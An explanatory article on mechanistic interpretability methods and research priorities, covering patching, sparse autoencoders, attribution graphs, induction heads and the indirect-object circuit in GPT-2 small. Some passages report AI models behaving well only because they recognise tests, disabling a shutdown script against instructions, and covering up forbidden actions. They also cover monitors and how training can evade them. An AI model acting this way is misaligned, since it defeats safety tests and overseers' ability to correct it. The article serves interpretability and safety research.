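# Which mechanistic questions matter most for large language models: the circuits behind capabilities and failures

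## What a circuit is and how researchers test for one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of this work is now on large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers pick one behaviour and look for the parts of the network that produce it and the connections between them. They call these parts and connections a circuit.

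Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. An English sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet" continues with "are", and one that begins "The key on the cabinet" continues with "is". The noun next to the verb doesn't determine the choice, since "cabinet" is singular in both. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, still chose the right verb on 99.8% of such prompts.

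### From text to a score for every word

A language model takes a text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers mostly measure the difference between two logits, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A difference of 3 makes "are" about twenty times as probable as "is".

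Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of its own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the process as a running sum:

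r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the residual stream after layer i at one token position, a(i) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and m(i) is the output of its MLP. The sum starts from r(0), the token's initial vector. Every component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, and a final matrix turns the last vector into logits.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head computes a weight for each position up to the current one (the attention pattern) and adds a transformed mixture of the vectors at the heavily weighted positions to the current position's vector. An MLP layer processes each position separately, through thousands of units called neurons. In the example, the model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", the last token, but the plural enters at "keys", so at least one head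 must carry that information from "keys" to "cabinet". Finding out which head does this, and in which layer, takes an experiment.

Researchers can also use this sum for direct logit attribution, which splits a logit difference into one contribution per component. This works because the final vector is the sum of the component outputs, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that vector. A difference of 3 might include +0.8 from one head and −0.2 from one MLP. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities partly because of this near-linearity. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. Direct logit attribution describes one observed run and involves no intervention. It also misses indirect effects. An early-layer head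 that moves the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet" may get a score near zero if later components turn that information into a preference for "are".

### Neurons, features and replacement models

Whole heads and MLP layers take part in many unrelated tasks. Neurons are smaller, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons as a direction in activation space. The model can tolerate the overlap because few concepts occur at once. A direction that represents a recognisable concept is called a feature.

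The explanation has gaps. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance when the features are perpendicular to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Concepts in real text are correlated, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) says that most studies of superposition used idealised settings with uncorrelated features.

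Researchers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to try to recover the features. It rewrites a vector of activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from them. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and it also penalises activity in the dictionary to keep most entries at zero. A transcoder has the same sparse middle, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that quite different dictionaries can reach similar training scores, so a good fit does not prove that a dictionary is the right one. On its own, a feature is a correlational finding, a pattern in activations that tends to accompany a concept.

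It is also unclear how much researchers need the dictionaries. Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from SAE features with circuits built from plain MLP neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely, making the neuron circuits as small as the SAE ones. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output instead of the activations inside it, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger. However, agreement templates are an easy case, and a small circuit may still be hard to understand.

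Transcoders became central to the field through attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with this transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

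That is too loose to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add error terms to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local version then matches the original output exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a plain sum over earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each term is an edge of the graph, equal to the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of the paths connecting it to the target. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers group similar features by hand, then change features in the original model to see whether the effects agree with the graph.

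One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching initials, and suppressing the features for a word weakened its initial. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature had a rank correlation of 0.72. Agreement was fairly good one layer after a change and got much worse over many layers. So a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the causal evidence comes from the interventions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for open-weight models, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

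With the attention patterns fixed, a graph of the cabinet example could show a plural feature at "keys" feeding the logit for "are", but not why a head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet". Agreement depends mostly on that choice. Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Patching "keys" into "key"

Activation patching is older than attribution graphs and remains the basic causal test. It means replacing an activation in one run with the same activation from another run, to see whether the output changes. With made-up but plausible numbers, it goes like this:

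1. Run the clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", and save every activation. The logit difference, "are" minus "is", comes to 3.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". The difference comes to −1, in favour of "is".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one head at "cabinet", with its saved value from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute.
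4. Read off the new difference. If it is 1, the patch has closed half of the gap between −1 and 3, a score of 0.5.
5. Repeat for other heads, layers and positions.

The scale in step 4, which sets the corrupted run at 0 and the clean run at 1, is common. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it.

If the researcher patches the whole residual stream at one position, the results at both ends of the sweep are predictable. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the noun, so copying the clean vector there restores the full 3. After the last layer, only the vector at "cabinet" affects the next token, so the patch works only there. In the layers between, the effect moves from the noun to "cabinet", and the attention heads in those layers may have carried the plural information.

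Patching is precise because the two prompts are otherwise identical. But it therefore misses components that respond in the same way to both prompts, such as any that prepare for a verb whether it is singular or plural, however important they are. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corrupted prompt and metric could change the interpretation of a result.

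The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore "are". Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the model needs that activation to keep "are". If the output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output, but corrupting A changes nothing because B still produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy in backup heads, which become active when researchers disable the main head and, in one study, made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

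Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, a circuit diagram tends to treat that effect as fixed, but it might change when an earlier head changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single-site patching leaves untested in idealised linear connections with interactions up to the third degree. It missed 30% of the dimensions of that space of hypotheses with two sites, and 71.4% with five. They then measured one real connection, in a much-studied name-copying circuit of the small model GPT-2, by changing both heads. The later head's effect shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size. Assuming a fixed effect was therefore harmless for that connection, though the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

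### Ablation, gradients, probes and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. Researchers set the component's activation to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is somewhat better because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Ablation is an intervention, so it gives causal evidence, but it is less targeted than patching. Zeroing a head at "cabinet" removes all the information the head carries there, not just information about plurality, and may put the model into a state that no real text produces.

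Patching every connection in a large model takes too many runs, so researchers estimate the results from gradients. The gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes when an activation changes slightly. Kisako and colleagues used a version called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It scores the connection from component i to component j by multiplying the change in i's output between the corrupted and clean prompts by the average gradient of the logit difference at j's input, taken over several steps between the two prompts. They used five steps and 500 prompt pairs per task, and in their main analysis kept the highest-scoring 2.5% of connections. The scores approximate causal effects without intervening on the model, so researchers still need to test the selected circuit by intervention.

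A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A probe might read "plural subject" from the vector at "cabinet" with near-perfect accuracy. This correlation shows that the information is present there, but the model may not use it to choose its verb. The same caution applies to newer methods that translate activations into words.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or by scaling components. If adding a "plural" vector at "cabinet" changes "is" to "are", the vector caused the change. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle and warn against inferring more from it, since it may mix several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally take. Their pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported.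 The raters judged partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of careless wording than of false results.

### Scoring a whole circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test all of it together. They run the clean prompt, keep the circuit's own activations, and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives. With m for the logit difference,

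F = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

If the score is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2.6 for the circuit, then F = (2.6 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, so the circuit reproduces 90% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

Kisako and colleagues, who average the score F over prompt pairs, point out that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, unlike a true percentage, and that a small gap between the clean and corrupted scores inflates it. If the clean score is 0.2 and the corrupted score is 0.1, a shift of 0.1 changes F by 1. Some heads also push the model away from the right answer. A circuit that leaves all of those out can reach an F of 1 with only half of the helpful heads, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda called unsolved. Definitions of the score also vary. Arora and colleagues replace what lies outside the circuit with average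 activations and measure against a baseline in which they ablate everything. They add a second score, completeness, which measures how much behaviour is left after they ablate the circuit itself and should be near 0.

A high F alone is therefore modest evidence, and it doesn't rule out another circuit scoring as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

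### Where, how and why it goes wrong

Even a circuit that passes all of these tests may answer only one of three quite different questions.

Patching is good at finding where a computation happens. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes it as identifying where information takes effect during a run. For the cabinet sentence, it would produce a list of heads and neurons, and the layers in which information about the plural moves from "keys" to "cabinet".

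*What algorithm do those components carry out?* The model might find the grammatical subject and copy its number, or it might copy the number of the first noun in the sentence. Both rules give "are" for "keys" and "is" for "key", so patching between these two prompts can't show which rule the model uses. A prompt such as "Behind the keys, the cabinet" is a better test, because the first-noun rule predicts "are" and the grammatical rule predicts "is".

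A failure mechanism is the part of a model's computation that produces a characteristic error. For example, a model might write "The keys on the cabinet is" because the plural signal from "keys" never reached the last position, or because it did but was outweighed by a stronger singular signal from "cabinet". The first problem calls for strengthening the heads that carry the plural signal, and the second for weakening the signal from the nearer noun. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to run the experiments on prompts where the model fails, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 on correct answers is compatible with both.

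## How researchers have decided which questions to ask

Researchers choose a behaviour to explain before they use activation patching or attribution graphs. In 2022 they mostly chose behaviours they had a fair chance of explaining completely. By the end of 2026 two of the best-known teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were choosing behaviours that worried them and were content with partial explanations. Other researchers think this gives up on full understanding too early.

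### Small networks and exact answers

The earlier attitude shows in Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, sorted many of the problems by the kind of network to study: toy language models with only a few layers, ordinary language models (circuits "in the wild"), and networks that learn a single algorithmic task. Other posts covered superposition and what happens inside a network during training.

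Small networks are easier to study because a researcher can look at every attention head, and an algorithmic task has an exact right answer to check an explanation against. There was also some reason to expect the findings to carry over to larger models, because researchers had found heads that continue repeated sequences in two-layer models and then found similar heads in much larger ones. Nanda was also recruiting, and said in his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that it was partly an advertisement for the series. He presumably valued a problem more if a newcomer could finish it.

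An early objection came in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, held after the first results from sparse dictionaries. One participant said that existing work failed to explain much of what made models perform well. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) objected to the questions themselves and wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs were. Tan thought it was "cool" to learn how a model does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), but only if the insight or the technique helped with higher-level reasoning.

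### From a list of circuits to a list of goals

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues started by considering what people might want to do with the answers. The review, whose 29 authors include Nanda, sorts the open problems into three groups.

Problems of method concern how to divide a network into parts, describe what each part does, and check those descriptions. Problems of application concern how to use the results to monitor and audit models, control them, predict their behaviour, improve their training, or learn from them things that people don't know. The last group covers social and philosophical problems, including how technical progress could become useful to policymakers.

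The review defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that the testers thought of. By the review's standard, a circuit diagram for subject-verb agreement is of little use until someone can use it to predict the verb in a sentence nobody has tried, such as "Behind the keys, the cabinet".

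Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this kind of prediction from predicting which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning. A developer who could see the parts of a dangerous skill forming might get a warning before any test score rose. Using circuits this way is much harder than using them to explain a behaviour the model already has, and they write that the field still had much work left on most of its goals.

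The review argues against guessing a network's mechanism from its behaviour, because networks often solve problems in ways that people would not. Some image models identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small transformer learned modular addition with a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. These cases favour reverse engineering, which starts from the network's parts and works out what they do. Starting instead from a human concept such as deception and looking for components that match it is often quicker, but it can miss anything for which people have no concept yet.

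The review also distinguishes asking how a model solves a general class of problems from asking why it made one particular decision. It reserves the word "mechanistic" for work on the general question. Much of the later work returned to particular decisions, especially alarming ones.

### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

By July 2025 Nanda had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer whole models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, summarised the new aim as identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. In December Nanda's team at Google DeepMind declared the change as its policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

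The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to turn out well. Its members now look for problems whose solutions would help achieve this, prefer those where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress on a proxy task. A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones. One example is getting a model to reveal a goal that other researchers have trained into it. A proxy task is good only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the larger goal.

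Some of the team's reasons were encouraging. Newer models showed behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests or cheating on them, which earlier models did not. But the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing methods worked poorly on large models, long written reasoning and agents that act over many steps. Full reverse-engineering still seemed a long way off. Sparse dictionaries left errors that showed no sign of going away, and models often compensated for the loss of a component, which made the results of interventions harder to interpret.

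The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests unexpectedly showed the rate of misaligned behaviour dropping to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's group built a steering vector for this awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

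Google DeepMind regards this as a well-chosen problem. The tests had stopped working on a real model, and the usual remedy, more realistic test data, is very hard to produce. SAEs did no better than the simple vector, despite the effort the field had put into them. Researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognised a test.

The 8% figure does not by itself prove that awareness of the test had been suppressing bad behaviour, because a steering vector can have side effects. The team calls this a core difficulty. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone, so silence about the test was a poor guide to what the steering had done.

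The team judged its own past work by the same standard. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how well a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed the activations. Reconstruction error fell, but it was unclear what this meant for understanding the models. The researchers learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help them find things they had not thought to look for, but the team concluded that this did not justify the field's level of investment and gave SAE research a lower priority.

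It also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one test, a model worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and could disable a script that would shut it down before it had finished. Models sometimes did so, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, and found that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

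Some work in this programme still concerns capabilities. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, asked what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued reasonably well. They suspected that training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is good evidence about timing, but it doesn't show how the base model backtracks once it has started.

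The post acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. Lindsey is wary of relying on such tasks too early. According to the post, his group explores an interesting behaviour without a clear goal and uses objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end. The post suggests that this works partly because the group sees new frontier models first. It advises other researchers to set a time limit on exploration and to be wary of very small models such as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not generalise. That advice counts against much of Nanda's 2022 list.

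### The case for full understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal defence of the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao gives two main reasons for pursuing it.

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a software debugger. A programmer can hunt for a bug by printing out a few values at a time, but each attempt yields only a little information, which may mislead. A debugger exposes the running program and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming against its developers.

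The other reason to understand why an alignment method works is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why the method works can tell which changes might break it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works and can't predict when it will break again.

Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with activations predicted from a written explanation of the feature, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest metrics available, which leaves plenty of room for progress but makes it impossible to tell which method is ahead,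 so for now researchers use weaker tests. Gao wants the field to move to stricter ones, and to reward papers for rigour even when their results look no more impressive than earlier results.

Gao cites models trained with mostly zero weights as evidence of progress. Their circuits are orders of magnitude simpler than the best-known circuit of 2022. The next goal might be an interpretable GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT models. Patterns found there could help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. This resembles the old hope for toy models, except that researchers would now design the model to be easy to interpret.

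One commenter on the post questioned whether the goal makes sense. They argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one narrow question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. They saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are just much more robust. They still wanted most of these projects to continue, since the work may carry over better to very different systems.

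Another reply gives what may be the best argument on Gao's side. If developers use an internal warning signal to decide how to train a model, they may end up with a model that no longer triggers the signal but behaves as badly as before. Every pragmatic method that supplies such a signal has this limit. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would give developers a chance to correct the cause of the problem.

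Much of the disagreement is about time. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI arrived in two to five. The commenter who raised the problem of evasion would call an agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is also pursuing long-term work. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the search for mechanistic explanations that could detect misalignment as "an ambitious bet". The pragmatic side has the better results so far. Gao's post has nothing comparable to the Sonnet 4.5 audit, since it gives no example of a full explanation fixing a problem in a frontier model. But success on a current model can't settle the argument from future models, which is about what will keep working.

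### Decisions, incidents and monitors

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that both camps could apply. They call work actionable if its insights guide people to take actions they would not otherwise have taken, towards some goal outside interpretability. They grade work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "Could inform safety research" scores low, and a specification with implementation details scores high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

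Early circuit papers score low on both scales, though Orgad and colleagues still call such exploration imperative. Methods that edit a fact stored in a model's weights score high on both. Researchers tend to compare interpretability methods with one another, but a fair comparison must also include rewriting the prompt and fine-tuning the model, which a developer could do instead. Those ordinary methods often did better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. An intervention should also leave unrelated abilities intact and work in more than one model or setting.

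The paper gives special attention to failures such as hallucination, bias, the loss of old knowledge during new training, and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. These have persisted as models grew, and some have become worse. Standard evaluations detect these failures but don't explain them. Even a partial explanation can help researchers avoid working on the wrong fix by ruling out some causes.

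However, one of the paper's own examples began with a capability. Researchers had identified attention heads that help transformers learn from examples in the prompt. Older state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, lacked such a mechanism. According to Orgad and colleagues, this finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model. Researchers would have found it hard to promise such a result in advance. The interpretability researcher David Bau defends curiosity-driven work for much the same reason. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to track usefulness without demanding it of every project at once.

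Anthropic's team announced its own change of direction in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter horizon than Google DeepMind's ten years.

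The team has three research directions. The first is monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, which has become more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative. The second is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic needed to explain such incidents to the public. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision. The 2025 review had treated this kind of question, about a particular decision, as separate from mechanistic work.

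The third direction is basic science about how models think and how training generalises. Lindsey writes that developers increasingly need interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. So the team has kept some long-range questions, including one of the review's two kinds of prediction. But it now studies them at several levels of description, not just circuits.

### Ranking two questions

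None of these researchers published a complete list of criteria. Most of their arguments rest on severity, tractability, whether an answer would change a decision, and whether a simpler method would do. Gao adds whether the answer will outlast current models. How often a failure occurs gets surprisingly little attention, although it matters a lot to ordinary users. Orgad and colleagues come closest to considering it when they focus on failures that persist as models grow.

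The table applies these criteria to one question about a capability and one about a failure. The entries are rough judgements.

| Criterion | How does a model add two numbers? | Does a model behave well only because it recognises a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low, since people can check a sum | High, since it can make a safety test worthless |
| Frequency | Sums are common | Common enough in Sonnet 4.5 to hide the problem; varies by model |
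| Tractability | High: short prompts and exact answers | Moderate: steering is easy, but its effects are hard to interpret |
| Would an answer change a decision? | Hard to name one in advance | Yes, on whether to trust an audit before release |
| Would a simpler method do? | Yes, if the aim is a correct sum | Often not, because realistic tests are hard to build |
| Would the answer last? | Perhaps, if other models use the same algorithm | Uncertain, since a new model may need a new vector |

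Researchers who care most about tractability will start with addition, as Nanda encouraged people to do in his list. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have good reason to start with the test. Under Gao's criterion, addition could come first again, because an algorithm that many models share may be worth more in the long run than a vector that works on one of them.

A question about a failure does not always deserve priority, either. Resistance to shutdown is about as severe as failures get, but a change to the prompt resolved the case that Google DeepMind studied, without any need to find a circuit. Other failures are hard to diagnose without first studying the related capability. For example, to explain why a model writes the wrong verb after "The keys on the cabinet", it helps to know which attention heads carry the plural signal when it gets the verb right.

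## Copying a name from earlier in the text

Copying is one of the capabilities whose circuits researchers understand best. The standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). They want to know which components let the model choose "Mary" over "John".

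The task was a typical choice for 2022, since even GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gets it right. Few people need the explanation for its own sake, but researchers have re-examined the circuit so often that it is a good case for judging how much to believe a reported circuit.

### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

A simpler kind of copying came first. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, "Smith" is a good guess for the next token. In general, after a sequence A B … A, the guess is B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the attention heads that make this guess, which they call induction heads. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

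1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "Smith" now includes the information that "Mary" came just before.
2. At the second "Mary", the induction head attends to positions that follow an earlier "Mary". It therefore attends to "Smith" and raises the logit of "Smith".

A head's attention is determined by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it could attend to. Without the first step, the key at "Smith" would have no information about "Mary". This is why ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for these heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output raises that token's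 logit.

Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens better the more text it has processed. They measured this as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The new errors that models made after this change were also consistent with the hypothesis. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

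Two changes can coincide because they share a cause, such as the model learning to combine layers at all. To test this, the researchers altered the architecture so that each key blended the current token's key with the previous one:

k(j) ← σ(α)·k(j) + (1 − σ(α))·k(j−1)

Here j is the position, and σ(α) is a learned weight between 0 and 1, separate for each head. The change lets a single layer do induction. With it, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and described their evidence for those models as correlational.

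A later paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), partly explains when induction heads appear during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until one appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it.

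### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" also means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that induction heads contribute much less to this kind of learning than function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's activation with its average from unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

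Ablating FV heads reduced accuracy much more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads also seemed to do some harm at first, but heads with high induction scores tend to have high FV scores too, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the top 2% of FV heads left intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

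This doesn't overturn the earlier measurements, but it was a mistake to treat two abilities with the same name as one behaviour. Induction heads mattered more than FV heads for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Induction heads are also still essential for predicting repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences.

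Induction heads and FV heads may still be related. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads began with high induction scores, which later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models develop FV heads. Researchers could test this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still develop.

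### From "John" to "Mary" in GPT-2 small

Simple induction would not solve the Mary and John sentence, because the last word is "to" and the earlier "to" was followed by "the". The model needs a way to copy a name and a way to reject the wrong one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small copies a name from earlier in the text. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. The paper proposes that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left.

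The researchers worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one head to a chosen target. All other heads keep their original outputs on that route. The researchers took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They first looked for heads that directly affected the answer, then for heads that affected those, and so on.

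On the example sentence, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads do a similar job by attending to "went", the token after the first "John". They depend on previous-token heads, which have already copied information about "John" to "went".
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They change the queries of the name-mover heads so that these attend less to either "John".
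3. The name-mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

| Kind of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
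| Name-mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

There is good evidence that the name movers copy the names they attend to. When the researchers calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers have the opposite effect and make the model less confident, perhaps because this limits the loss when a prediction is wrong.

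The inhibition heads could be passing on either the name "John" or its position. To separate the two, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with different names, or with the first two names swapped. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

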